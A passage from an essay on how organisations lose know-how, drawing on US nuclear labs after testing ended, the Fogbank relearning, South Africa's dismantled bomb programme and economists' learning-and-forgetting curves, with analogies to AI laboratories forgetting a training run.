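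The argument now supports only the weaker claim that losing tacit knowledge would delay the rebuilding of nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things and can steady a situation that might otherwise change too fast. After a long enough gap, even a country with complete records would need considerable effort to rebuild its weapons, and in a reasonably open world others might notice before it finished. Dennis similarly concluded that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop for that reason alone. The delay is useful only if somebody is watching and can respond, so MacKenzie and Spinardi wanted to combine it with control of nuclear material and efforts to change what governments want.

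They also thought the skills could disappear without anyone deciding to disarm. A ban on nuclear tests would leave the weapons and documents in place, but the people who had developed their judgement through testing would eventually retire.

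## American weapons laboratories after nuclear testing stopped

The United States has stopped testing nuclear weapons twice, and the two pauses provide a rough check on the prediction that skills fade when people cannot practise them. The first pause, from late 1958 to September 1961, was a voluntary moratorium that Britain and the Soviet Union also observed while the three governments negotiated a ban. The second began in 1992, and within thirty years most of the people who had taken a design through a full test had retired.

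### The moratorium of 1958

MacKenzie and Spinardi treated the first pause in testing as a precedent. It lasted only three years, but in that time senior staff left the laboratories, and those who remained came to trust their computer models more than they had when they could check them with tests. After testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected a weapon.

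A single bad prediction is weak evidence of forgetting. New designs replaced old ones quickly in the 1950s, so the designers may never have known much about ageing and might have made the same mistake if testing had continued. The change in their confidence is stronger evidence. They came to trust their models more during the years when they had the least opportunity to check them, and they discovered the error only because testing resumed. A team can evidently lose judgement without noticing. If an AI laboratory gave up large training runs, its staff could go on extrapolating from small models, and nothing would show them that their forecasts had become worse.

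### What replaced the tests

The second pause in testing began after Congress voted for a moratorium in 1992, and within months the money for underground tests was gone. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (McNamara, 2006), an anthropologist's study of Los Alamos after the Cold War, reports that engineers left half-finished experimental assemblies hanging above the Nevada desert.

Hugh Gusterson's essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, describes the meeting that decided what would happen next. He interviewed ten people who attended. The moratorium still allowed up to fifteen tests, and the laboratories wanted them. In May 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, invited the laboratory directors to make their case over two days. She also invited three physicists who supported a ban. The directors did badly, and on the second afternoon one of them offered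 to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories could have the same resources they had had for testing.

That offer became stockpile stewardship, the programme for maintaining American nuclear weapons without exploding any. Its annual budget grew from about $4.5 billion at the start to more than $8 billion by 2015. The money paid for the world's most powerful laser, some of its fastest computers, and underground experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. The laboratories could also recruit and train new scientists.

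The designers lost their central experiment but still had plenty of other work on the same weapons, so their experience after 1992 is a poor test of the effects of complete inactivity. The factories are a better test, because parts of the production system closed altogether around the end of the Cold War and nobody paid the workers to practise something similar afterwards. Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* puts the Cold War workforce at more than 100,000 skilled people in nine states, who had produced some 70,000 warheads.

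It's hard to know how much weight to give the laboratories' own statements. Before the ban, their managers insisted that only tests could show whether ageing weapons still worked. Within a decade they were saying they could manage without tests, and Gusterson was struck by how thoroughly Livermore had brought its staff to agree with the reversal. Both positions suited the laboratories' budgets at the time. The managers may have sincerely changed their minds as the new machines arrived, but their stated confidence doesn't show whether the designers' judgement survived.

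Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer who had publicly supported a ban, disagreed with the laboratories both times. He wanted factories to replace ageing weapons with identical copies of successfully tested designs, which is close to what Russia later did. Under stewardship, American weapons change a little each time engineers refurbish them, and designers must judge whether the changes matter. Kidder's plan would have relied less on designers' judgement, but it depended on factories being able to reproduce the old weapons exactly.

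### Three generations of designers

Gusterson, who began his fieldwork at Livermore in 1987, has described three generations of weapons designers. The first worked out the basic designs in the 1940s and 1950s and had great freedom to invent. The second refined those designs at established laboratories and learned by seeing their own predictions succeed or fail in desert tests. The third has learned from computer programs and smaller experiments, and its members may spend a whole career without seeing one of their designs explode. The room for originality had already narrowed a good deal by the second generation, so testing bans only partly explain why a young designer today has less to discover than Edward Teller did.

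During the Cold War, newcomers had also gained standing by taking a design through a nuclear test, which showed senior designers whose judgement they could rely on. Gusterson thinks Livermore found new forms of apprenticeship and new ways of ranking expertise after 1992, but he could not establish whether the new system rewards the same ability. A senior designer told him in 1995 that an inexperienced designer with a computer program is like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced that their judgement is excellent.

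When Gusterson last visited Livermore, the designers were very confident in the weapons. They said that experiments and simulations supported the same conclusions, and that designers largely agreed with one another. Their agreement is less reassuring if they all learned from the same programs than if they reached it independently.

The National Ignition Facility, a new laser, was one of the few places where experiments could still show that the simulations were wrong. According to a 2012 Department of Energy report, its shots were producing less energy than the programs had predicted. Its former director had forecast that by late 2012 it would reach ignition, the point where more energy comes out than goes in. It did so in December 2022, after ten more years of shots and corrections. The failed forecast shows that able people with excellent computers could be confidently wrong for years,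 and that they improved once they had results to learn from. It does not show that the weapons were unreliable, because the experiments used tiny fusion targets rather than stored warheads, whose designs had passed full tests long before.

McNamara saw the same worry at Los Alamos, where she spent six years as an observer and researcher from 1997. Staff who heard that she was an anthropologist joked about being relics and dinosaurs. One senior engineer, whose office was decorated with souvenirs from twenty years of tests, asked her how to "save a dying culture". He found it difficult to attract new staff and feared that younger colleagues who had never worked at the Nevada site might be unable to carry out a test if the government asked for one.

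Yet McNamara concluded that the weapons programmes were "remarkably healthy" nearly fifteen years after the last test. Many of the most experienced people had left, but no one was openly challenging the credibility of the weapons, and Congress was considering a new warhead that the laboratories intended to certify without testing. She attributed this to the community, which had kept its identity and sense of purpose and could therefore pass on its ways of working. Her evidence that the institution survived is stronger than her evidence that its skills did. An organisation can keep its budget, recruits and reputation while its members get worse at something they no longer have to do, so the engineer's fear about the younger staff could be correct even if everything McNamara wrote about the laboratory's health was true.

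### Knowledge that sits between specialties

In 2007 Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, gave the most direct reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi. He thought they had focused too much on individual designers' judgement. The ability to produce a weapon was spread over many specialties, and no designer had more than part of it. It therefore also depended on how well people in these specialties could work together, which he called "transactional knowledge". For instance, a physicist may want a part that an engineer considers impossible to make, and somebody has to know which of the two can give way and how far.

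On this view, the retirement of the test-trained designers is less disastrous than it seems, because most of the know-how lies elsewhere. Sims also argued that the knowledge had changed into new skills, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi expected it to vanish. People who could no longer explode weapons became expert at simulating them and at assessing how old ones had aged.

But transactional knowledge can fade too, even if every individual remains competent. Sims found an example in the Reliable Replacement Warhead, the new design that Congress was considering when McNamara wrote. Designers and engineers had to relearn how to cooperate on a new weapon. Nobody had removed this ability on purpose, and they had no obvious document to consult. They regained it during the project, when they again had a shared problem to solve.

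The example is encouraging but limited. Congress soon stopped paying for the warhead and no factory produced it, so the project showed that the two groups could draw up a design together, but not whether it would have worked. Sims was also employed by a laboratory that by then had a strong reason to say its knowledge was intact. And a new skill can replace an old one only if it gives correct answers to the old questions, which nobody could check without a test.

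Sims accepted that if the laboratories closed completely, uninvention would follow within a generation or two, much as MacKenzie and Spinardi had predicted. He disagreed with them about what happens when the organisation stays open but loses one central activity. The record since 1992 favours Sims on this point, since the laboratories adapted far better than the warnings of the 1980s implied. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, considered full closure and argued that for disarmament to last, a state must take apart a whole system. This involves the erosion of tacit knowledge, the loss of materials and institutions, and a change in what people think nuclear weapons are for.

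Sims's argument implies that whether an AI laboratory's team stays together matters as much as what its members remember. If AI systems handled the exchanges between the data, training and evaluation groups during an accelerated run, each group might keep its own skills but no longer know how to work with the others after a rollback. The warhead project suggests that such a team could recover fairly quickly if it stayed together and had a reason to try. A laboratory that wanted to prevent another accelerated run would have to do much more than withdraw the models and give the same people other work.

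### Fogbank

The factories had a clearer measure of success than the designers did, because a material either meets its specification or does not. In the 1980s, the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for some American warheads. The government ended production in the early 1990s and dismantled the facility, except for a pilot plant that made small quantities for testing. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for American warheads, began work on refurbishing the W76, a warhead carried by submarines, and needed Fogbank again.

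The fullest public account of what followed is the US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit written for Congress. The NNSA had kept few records of the original process, and almost everyone with production expertise had retired or left. Managers knew this and listed Fogbank among the project's greatest risks from the start. They drew up a sensible plan: staff would relearn the process in the pilot plant while a new facility was being built, and would develop a material that was easier to make as a fallback.

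They carried out little of it on time. Planners had decided that two years would be enough to perfect the process, so they set March 2005 as the opening date and worked backwards, with no allowance for delays. The facility was Y-12's first new manufacturing facility in thirty years, and the builders were out of practice too. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments, and argued with the NNSA over which safety rules applied. The facility opened about a year late. The pilot plant had lost its funding to higher-priority projects in 2003. When the money returned in 2004, staff found that certain techniques strongly affected product quality, but they did less of this work than they had planned. The NNSA had dropped the fallback material early on, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. Its own review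 of an earlier refurbishment had warned that this kind of reasoning is often wrong.

In March 2007 the NNSA discovered problems in the final batches. It responded with an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the laboratories and factories, but it could not meet its target of finishing the first refurbished warhead that September. The first one was ready a year later. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop the alternative material after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians on standby. (Some accounts add the $23 million a second time and arrive at $92 million.)

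Los Alamos published its explanation in a 2009 *Nuclear Weapons Journal* article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". The new product had too little of an impurity that Fogbank needed to meet its quality standards. The impurity formed from a substance in the raw ingredients, which were not cleaned before use in the 1980s. By the 2000s, the ingredients went through a new cleaning step that removed the substance. The original makers had never realised that their process depended on it. Once investigators understood what it did, production staff could control the quality of Fogbank better than their predecessors had.

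Collins would call this unrecognised knowledge, but Fogbank is an odder case than the sapphire work. Nobody could have learned about the impurity by working alongside the Fogbank workers, because they did nothing to produce it. It happened to be in the ingredients they received. Even if all of them had still been at Y-12 in 2006, the first new batches might well have failed. Experienced people would probably have noticed sooner that something was wrong with the material, and might have guessed where to look. Better records would have helped only if someone had written down details of the ingredients that seemed irrelevant at the time.

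Something similar could easily happen in machine learning. Suppose a team repeats an old training run after a colleague has improved the filter that removes rubbish from the data, and the rubbish turns out to have been useful. Unlike Y-12, an AI laboratory can keep exact copies of the old data and the code that processed it. Engineers could compare the old and new versions to find the difference, as long as nobody had deleted the old one to save space.

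### Forgetting or bad management

In official answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for Fogbank and described the difficulties as normal for any complex new production line. It conceded that the departure of experienced staff "did complicate the task", and added that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

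Outside critics also doubted the story of lost expertise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that GAO had documented terrible management, not a shortage of technical ability. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* pointed out that people had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for building the Reliable Replacement Warhead. The group took the Los Alamos article to show that Fogbank production had only needed some emphasis. Both groups campaign against new nuclear weapons, so they had a reason to play down the problem, just as the warhead's supporters had a reason to exaggerate it.

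The dates give the critics some support. GAO noted that the facility's one-year delay in opening almost exactly matched the one-year delay to the warheads. The NNSA said that it had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008, roughly two years after the facility opened, which is as long as the planners had allowed for relearning. If the facility had opened on time, the programme might have had no significant delay. But the relearning would still have taken two years, even with help from several laboratories and factories and from private industry. Closing a production line and letting its workers go made that relearning necessary, and the managers then turned a predictable delay into a crisis.

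Production of Fogbank resumed after a gap of ten to twenty years, without the original staff and with few of their records, so it is an example of reinvention as much as of loss. It helped that the people who recovered the material knew it could be made, had a pilot plant, and could call on chemists and engineers who had spent those years on related work. A country that had closed its whole weapons complex would have had neither the plant nor these specialists.

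By 2007, computer models had improved enough to give the laboratories more confidence in the substitute material, which was cheaper and easier to make than Fogbank. The Navy still preferred Fogbank because it had been through nuclear tests. To refurbish another weapon, the B61 bomb, the NNSA needed a different material that it no longer produced. It tried to invent a replacement and failed, so it took the original material from retired bombs. An organisation that has lost a skill can sometimes manage for years on substitutes and old stock, so it may not find out how much it has lost until both run out.

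### Since Fogbank

The W76 refurbishment finished in December 2018. Meanwhile, the laboratories have worked hard to preserve what their staff know. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its security magazine to the subject, with articles on its archives and on new ways of teaching weapons work. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes one collection from Rocky Flats, a Colorado factory that made plutonium parts from 1952 until 1989. The collection consists of hundreds of boxes of laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical drawings in a Denver vault. These records are far better than those Y-12 kept of Fogbank, but they can contain only what the staff thought worth recording.

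The work has also changed. In *From Stewardship to Transformation* (Budil, Mason and McGill, 2025), the heads of the three weapons laboratories discuss a move from sustaining old weapons to modernising them. A return to designing and producing new weapons would give younger staff some of the practice that the engineer in McNamara's study feared they would never get, although simulations and small experiments would still have to replace full tests.

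Closed production lines still cause problems. In November 2026 the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) announced that the country could make a specialised weapons material for the first time in two decades. The material appears to be a metal alloy from Y-12, which also had to relearn how to make Fogbank.

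## South Africa's deliberate dismantling of its bomb programme

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled its whole programme. Its government took the bombs apart, shredded the designs and closed the weapons plant. It kept the uranium, and it could not erase what some 400 former staff had learned.

The programme was small. Researchers at the Atomic Energy Board began in 1971 with explosives for mining and construction, and the government later turned their work into a weapons programme under Armscor, the state arms company. By late 1989 the programme had six complete devices and parts of a seventh. Stumpf (1995), who headed the board's successor, the Atomic Energy Corporation, put the cost at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million.

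### From the order to the inspections

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. The bombs no longer had a clear purpose, and they hindered better relations with other countries. De Klerk ordered a study of how to get rid of them, and Stumpf chaired the committee that carried out the work. The dates below come from Stumpf and from *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors checked the result.

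| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | The government decides to stop making weapons |
| 1 February 1990 | The plant that enriched uranium for the bombs closes |
| 26 February 1990 | De Klerk orders the dismantling in writing |
| July 1990 | Staff start taking the devices apart |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons |
| 6 September 1991 | The last weapons uranium returns to the Atomic Energy Corporation |
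| November 1991 | International inspections begin |
| 17–23 March 1993 | De Klerk orders the destruction of the documents, and staff destroy most of them within a week |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells Parliament about the programme |
| September 1993 | The IAEA reports no sign of any usable weapons components |

South Africa kept the dismantling secret for more than three years, as it had the bombs themselves. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an enthusiasts' website, workers removed walls and broke up the concrete floor of the uranium workshop, partly so that officials could plausibly deny that the programme had existed. Inspectors still soon suspected that it had, because the country had declared a large stock of weapons-grade uranium.

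De Klerk (1993), in *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, said that an independent auditor had overseen the destruction of all the hardware and design information. But inspectors who visited the following month found that some components, photographs and drawings still remained, and recommended destroying any that could reveal the design.

The inspectors also had to decide what "destroyed" meant. One of their tests was whether restoring an item would be faster or cheaper than designing or building it again. An item could pass this test even if someone could still build a new one from scratch. The South Africans could meet this standard for metal parts and drawings, but not for what their engineers remembered.

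Destroying records also made the inspectors' job harder. Nobody had documented the dismantling of the experimental devices, and the inspectors asked the government to keep its remaining archive for three more months in case they had further questions. An AI laboratory trying to forget an accelerated run would face the same conflict, because the logs that could help someone repeat the run would also help an auditor confirm what the laboratory had deleted.

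### Four hundred people

The fullest account of the staff is *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007), a University of Pretoria study by André Buys, who had managed the weapons plant in the 1980s. Buys estimated that about 400 people worked directly on the programme over its lifetime, with about 230 there at the end. The Institute for Science and International Security puts the number at 300 in 1989. By both accounts, only about half of the workforce did weapons work. The institute reports that just 20 people built the devices in the early 1980s.

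Buys sent questionnaires to former staff in 2004 and received 118 usable replies. On average, respondents had joined at about 30, stayed for seven and a half years and left at 37. Many kept their jobs after 1989 because the bombs had to be dismantled and managers hoped to convert the plant to commercial work. The conversion failed. Layoffs began in 1991, and the plant closed in 1993. Of the respondents, 38 percent had been laid off, 31 percent had transferred within the state companies and 27 percent had resigned.

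A quarter of respondents said their next job was directly related to their old one, and another 37.5 percent said it was somewhat related. The rest made little or no use of what they had learned in the programme. Only 26 percent thought they had specialised skills that became obsolete when the programme ended. Most of the know-how was evidently ordinary engineering that people could keep using elsewhere, which made it difficult for the state to remove.

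### What shredding could achieve

South African History Online estimates that the government destroyed 12,000 documents, and notes that people later described this as a way to stop any later government from rebuilding the bomb. Newcomers such as a thief, a foreign buyer or a new team of engineers could no longer start from the drawings, test results and manufacturing instructions. The Nuclear Weapon Archive argues that later governments would have had to repeat much of the research.

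The former staff would have needed the documents much less. Unlike Britain's Los Alamos veterans, together they had done all of the original work. They would probably have remembered which approaches worked and how to organise the project, but not all the exact numbers, which the British had not fully remembered either. Nobody knows how long rebuilding would have taken, because South Africa has never tried.

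Reassembling the team might have been harder than finding a few leading scientists, because strict secrecy rules had limited each person's knowledge to what their job required. A new project would therefore have needed people from many specialties. The staff were also getting older, and someone who was 37 when the plant closed in 1993 turned 65 in 2021. For perhaps two decades after the shredding, a determined government could probably have found enough former staff to give it a substantial head start, though their memories would have been fading.

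The programme's own history suggests how useful such people can be. When Armscor took over in 1980, a small group of key staff moved with the designs. The new plant had to solve many production problems, but it completed its first device in 1982 and a fully qualified production model in August 1987. The IAEA attributed most of that delay to demanding safety and security requirements, so the delay is poor evidence that know-how was lost in the move. A team willing to accept a cruder weapon could have stopped much earlier.

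While trying to get rid of its knowledge of how to build a bomb, the government also kept the know-how for enriching uranium, even though getting enough material is usually the hardest part of making one. Thousands of operating records from the enrichment plant survived, and inspectors needed them to check that no uranium was missing. A second, larger plant made fuel for power stations until March 1995. De Klerk told Parliament that the enrichment technology was an important national asset.

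### A threat and a procurement network

In March 1994, a year after the shredding, 16 former employees threatened to sell the programme's secrets to the highest bidder unless they received better severance terms, worth more than $1 million in total. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *South Africa* (1994), a telegram that cited South African press reports, added that they had repeatedly offered to build bombs for anyone who would guarantee their salaries. Armscor obtained a court injunction forbidding them to reveal sensitive information, and they dropped the threat. Some later told Buys that they had been bluffing, though the bluff depended on others believing that they still knew something valuable.

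Their grievance was mostly about money. The average severance payment was less than two months' salary before 1992 and less than four months' afterwards, while laid-off staff were typically out of work for six months. Many wrongly believed that the government had set aside part of the dismantling budget for them. A third of respondents recalled no briefing on secrecy when they left, and the others disagreed about what they could discuss. One told Buys, "I talk freely but nobody is very interested".

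Buys rated the risk that former staff would help another country as moderate to high, and was surprised to find no case of it. Four respondents had received foreign offers of nuclear or arms work. But his list of former staff contained only one overseas address, so the survey could easily have missed people who had moved abroad. He recommended that departing weapons staff sign paid agreements never to do such work again, to supplement a 1993 law that made it a crime for any South African citizen to help develop nuclear weapons.

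However, some people connected with uranium enrichment were later linked to illicit nuclear trade. According to the University of Pretoria report, Johan Meyer, who had left the state enrichment corporation in 1980 and then supplied it with piping, became involved with A. Q. Khan's network. In 2004 two foreign nationals living in South Africa, Wisser and Geiges, faced charges of trying to procure enrichment equipment for Libya. They had long been associated with a company that, according to a state witness, had imported equipment for South Africa's own nuclear programme in the 1980s. Diplomats describing an IAEA report on Libya's suppliers also named South Africa (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2011).

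Meyer's case does not contradict the survey's clean result because Buys included only people who had worked directly on the explosives and weapons. That definition is reasonable for a study of bomb designers, but it excludes enrichment staff and contractors, whose skills the government had preserved and who could have civilian customers. An attempt to contain an AI laboratory's know-how could fail similarly if it covered the research team but not the engineers and suppliers who had built the computing systems.

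### Paying Soviet scientists to do something else

The Soviet Union's collapse left a far larger group of weapons workers in difficulty. About 750,000 people lived in Russia's ten closed nuclear cities, and 125,000 of them worked in the weapons enterprises. To stop people from selling their skills abroad, American programmes gave senior scientists grants for civilian research and encouraged Western companies to set up joint ventures that would employ others. Nobody expected the workers to forget their skills, and civilian research close to their old work may even have kept some of those skills fresh.

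The money was modest for the number of people involved. According to the University of Pretoria report, the United States pledged up to $30 million through 1999 for new businesses in the cities, or $240 for each weapons worker, although the government hoped private investors would add far more. Carrigan reported in 2007 that official reviews and academic studies had found slow progress after fifteen years.

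Few of these scientists went to hostile states, but that is weak evidence that the payments worked. South Africa gave its weapons staff little help, yet Buys found no sign that they had sold their skills. The comparison is rough, because a group of 400 is much less likely to include someone who sells their skills than a group of 125,000. Carrigan also pointed out that the programmes focused on experts leaving Russia and did little to monitor people arriving to learn. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

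### How reversible is it?

Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* offers a way to judge how fully South Africa dismantled its programme, by looking at materials, skills, institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons. Following earlier work on abandoned technologies, Ritchie uses the term weak decline for cases where a state breaks only the links between these elements. Each can then lie dormant until someone reconnects them. In strong decline the elements themselves are gone, and rebuilding is very hard but still possible. According to Ritchie, the American weapons complex was moving from weak toward strong decline in the 1990s until the government intervened.

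South Africa's bomb materials are only partly gone. Pretorius (2024), in *Staying the Course*, found that the country still has its highly enriched uranium, under international safeguards, and has not given up its right to enrich more. Its policymakers think it has disarmed enough, and would go further only as part of wider disarmament by other states. The skills dispersed in the early 1990s but took decades to leave the workforce.

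Institutions and meanings changed more quickly and completely. The weapons plant closed, inspectors received a standing invitation, and the new democratic government made opposition to nuclear weapons part of its foreign policy. Even among the former staff, 51 percent told Buys they were glad the programme had ended, although 66 percent felt a sense of loss. Only 14 percent thought the country should have kept its bombs.

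The case therefore fits Ritchie's view that disarmament depends on more than hardware. It also exposes a weakness in the framework, because Ritchie does not specify how much each element matters or whether one can make up for another. South Africa has stayed disarmed for more than thirty years, even though it kept its uranium and many of its experts were still of working age for much of that time. The most likely explanation is that no government wanted the bomb back. The case is good evidence that a state can lose the desire for a technology, but it provides little evidence about whether South Africa lost the ability to make a bomb.

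Christopher Ford, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, was more concerned with whether disarmed states would be able to rebuild their weapons. In a 2010 paper quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, he questioned the idea that such states could still deter one another by threatening to rebuild. He warned that what a country once knew about weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". Some experts told him that a workforce with no experience of building or testing existing American designs might barely be able to reproduce them quickly and reliably.

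Ford also stressed that there are many levels of such knowledge, and South Africa's bombs were far simpler than the American designs his experts had in mind. The first team, which had no veterans to learn from, took about six years to produce a device that was complete except for its uranium. A new team today might need almost as long, because it would have no drawings and few veterans to consult, but it would start with the uranium and the knowledge that a small group had managed it before. Ford's warning applies better to the reliable, fully qualified weapons that Armscor spent most of the 1980s developing.

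## Measured forgetting in shipyards, aircraft plants and individuals

The nuclear programmes lost skills over years or decades, but nobody measured what their staff could do before and after a pause, so the histories don't give a rate of loss. Manufacturers, however, record the labour that goes into each ship or aircraft. If a plant slows down for a year and then needs more hours to build the same thing, economists can estimate how much of its experience it has lost. Psychologists measure forgetting in individuals by teaching people a task and testing them again after a gap.

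### The learning curve

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright reported that aircraft took less labour to build as a factory's total output grew. The rule of thumb that came out of his work, as Benkard (2000) explains in *Learning and Forgetting*, is that labour per aircraft falls by 20 percent each time the total number built doubles. If the first aircraft takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the eighth 512. Economists write this as

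L = A × E^θ

Here L is the labour needed to build an aircraft, A is the labour the first one took, and E is experience, which Wright measured as the number built so far. The exponent θ is negative and determines how steeply labour falls as experience grows. For the 20 percent curve, θ is about −0.32, because 2 to the power −0.32 is about 0.8.

In shipbuilding and aircraft assembly, according to Benkard, the savings come mainly from workers getting better at a job by repeating it. Employers lose that skill when the workers leave. In chemicals and semiconductors, the savings come from engineers who study what the plant produces and keep making small changes to the process, which can remain in place after the engineers leave.

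The basic learning curve assumes that experience never fades. An aircraft finished twenty years ago counts as much as one finished last month, even if everyone who worked on the older one has retired.

### Adding forgetting to the curve

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, dropped that assumption. Their model replaces the running total with a stock of experience, K, that shrinks a little every month and grows with new output:

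K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the stock of knowledge in month t, q(t) is that month's output, and λ (lambda) is the share of the old stock that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, K is total output and the model reduces to the ordinary learning curve. If λ is below 1, the monthly rate of knowledge depreciation is 1 − λ.

If a plant stops producing, q is zero and each month multiplies its stock of experience by λ, so after n months it has λⁿ of its original experience. With a λ of 0.96, it keeps about 78 percent after six months and 61 percent after a year, and takes about seventeen months to lose half. With a λ of 0.75, it keeps about 18 percent after six months and 3 percent after a year, and takes less than two and a half months to lose half.

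The labour hours needed to build an aircraft vary with the plant's experience raised to the power θ, so they do not rise in proportion to the experience lost. Benkard estimated θ at about −0.63 for one airliner. With that exponent, a plant that lost 39 percent of its experience would need about 36 percent more labour for its next aircraft than if it had lost none. A plant that lost 97 percent would need roughly nine times as much labour as one that had lost none.

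The formula also implies that a plant working at a constant pace eventually stops improving, because its new experience then only replaces what it loses. Its stock of experience levels off at q/(1 − λ), which is twenty-five months' worth of output if λ is 0.96 but four months' worth if λ is 0.75.

### Liberty ships and the L-1011

Argote and colleagues tested the model on Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. They found that experience depreciated rapidly, and that total output greatly overstated how much of it the yards still had. The physicist César Hidalgo, in a 2025 book quoted in kingcnut's online essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts their estimate at a loss of 15 to 25 percent a month, or a λ between 0.75 and 0.85. Even at the slower rate, a yard that stopped for a year would have kept only 14 percent of its experience.

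Steady production makes forgetting hard to detect. Benkard points out that the same figures might fit 20 percent learning with no forgetting or 25 percent learning with 5 percent forgetting. The Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner, was a better test because demand for it was erratic. Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984, at rates from 4 to 42 a year, and gave him complete labour records for 238.

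At first the hours followed an ordinary learning curve. The 112th aircraft, in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to a second peak with the 181st aircraft, in March 1980, even though the production rate had recovered by then. An ordinary learning curve can't produce that pattern, because it depends on cumulative output, which never falls.

Benkard looked for the values of λ and θ that best fit these records. High costs might have led Lockheed to build fewer aircraft, so he used outside influences on orders and costs, such as world income and the price of oil, to isolate changes in output that Lockheed's own productivity had not caused. Adding forgetting to the model explained about three-quarters of the variation that the ordinary curve had left unexplained. His best estimate of the monthly λ was 0.960. He also tested whether a 1977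 strike, sudden changes in the rate of production or the price of materials could explain the rise, and none did.

Some of the extra labour came instead from a new model, the L-1011-500, which Lockheed introduced in 1978. It had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo hold. Lockheed built it in the same plants and on the same production line as the older versions, but Benkard estimated that only about 70 percent of the experience of building those versions carried over. The first L-1011-500 therefore needed about 25 percent more labour than an older version would have.

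In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) re-examined the wartime yards using new data from primary records in the National Archives, which were detailed enough to account for changes in what each yard was building. Thompson found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier estimates and concluded that they "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's range as 3 to 6 percent a month, which is hard to reconcile with zero unless the estimates were imprecise or varied with the version of the model. Hidalgo also says that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year, which is correct at 6 percent a month, but it would take almost two years at 3 percent.

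| Study | Product | Monthly λ | Experience left after a year without output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues | Liberty ships | 0.75 to 0.85, as Hidalgo reports it | 3% to 14% |
| Benkard | Lockheed L-1011 | 0.96 | 61% |
| Thompson | Liberty ships | 0.94 to 0.97, as Hidalgo reports it, and possibly 1 | 48% to 69%, and possibly all of it |

### Why the estimates differ

Two of these studies examined the same wartime industry. One estimated that a shipyard would lose nearly everything it had learned within a year, and the other that it might lose nothing. They disagree partly because the formula uses a single number for everything that makes labour hours rise after a slow period, so anything the economist leaves out of the model can look like forgetting.

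A change of product can be mistaken for forgetting. If a yard switches to an unfamiliar type of ship, its labor hours per ship rise even if nobody has forgotten anything. Benkard's results show a small effect of this kind. When he treated all L-1011s as the same aircraft, he estimated λ, the share of experience kept from one month to the next, at 0.952. When he allowed for the new version, the estimate rose to 0.960. Over a year, the plant would keep 55 percent of its experience at the first rate and 61 percent at the second.

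Parts shortages can also be mistaken for forgetting. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes work by the economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski on the L-1011 and a rival company's airliner, the MD-80. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked for the MD-80's manufacturer and knew that production was often short of parts, partly because airlines asked for components from unfinished aircraft to repair those already in service. A model that included parts shortages and strikes closely matched the MD-80's costs without assuming any organisational forgetting. For the L-1011, forgetting still played a part, but a much smaller one.

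They also found that costs rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. However, managers ran the production line during strikes and so kept in practice, which weakens this evidence. For the L-1011, they had no direct record of parts shortages and used a substitute measure. Even so, their work is a good reason to treat Benkard's 4 percent a month as closer to an upper estimate for that plant than a settled figure.

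Staff turnover is harder to classify, because a company loses experience when people leave even though no individual forgets anything. Lockheed's union contract added to this loss by letting senior workers claim better jobs when the company expanded and take junior workers' jobs when it cut back. A single vacancy could move as many as ten people into work they had to learn. Benkard admitted that "forgetting" might be the wrong word. His data covered the whole plant, so he could not tell how much of the loss came from fading skills and how much from people changing jobs.

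David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the effects of turnover from those of individual skill decay by studying ambulance crews in Mississippi. Their records covered every trauma call from 1991 to 2005 and identified the paramedics on each one. In their model, the experience of people who stay and people who leave can persist at different rates, and a newcomer's recent experience can count for less than a veteran's. Economists who have only company-wide figures must assume that all these people are interchangeable. Without that assumption, David and Brachet found that turnover contributed twice as much to organizational forgetting as the decay of individual skill.

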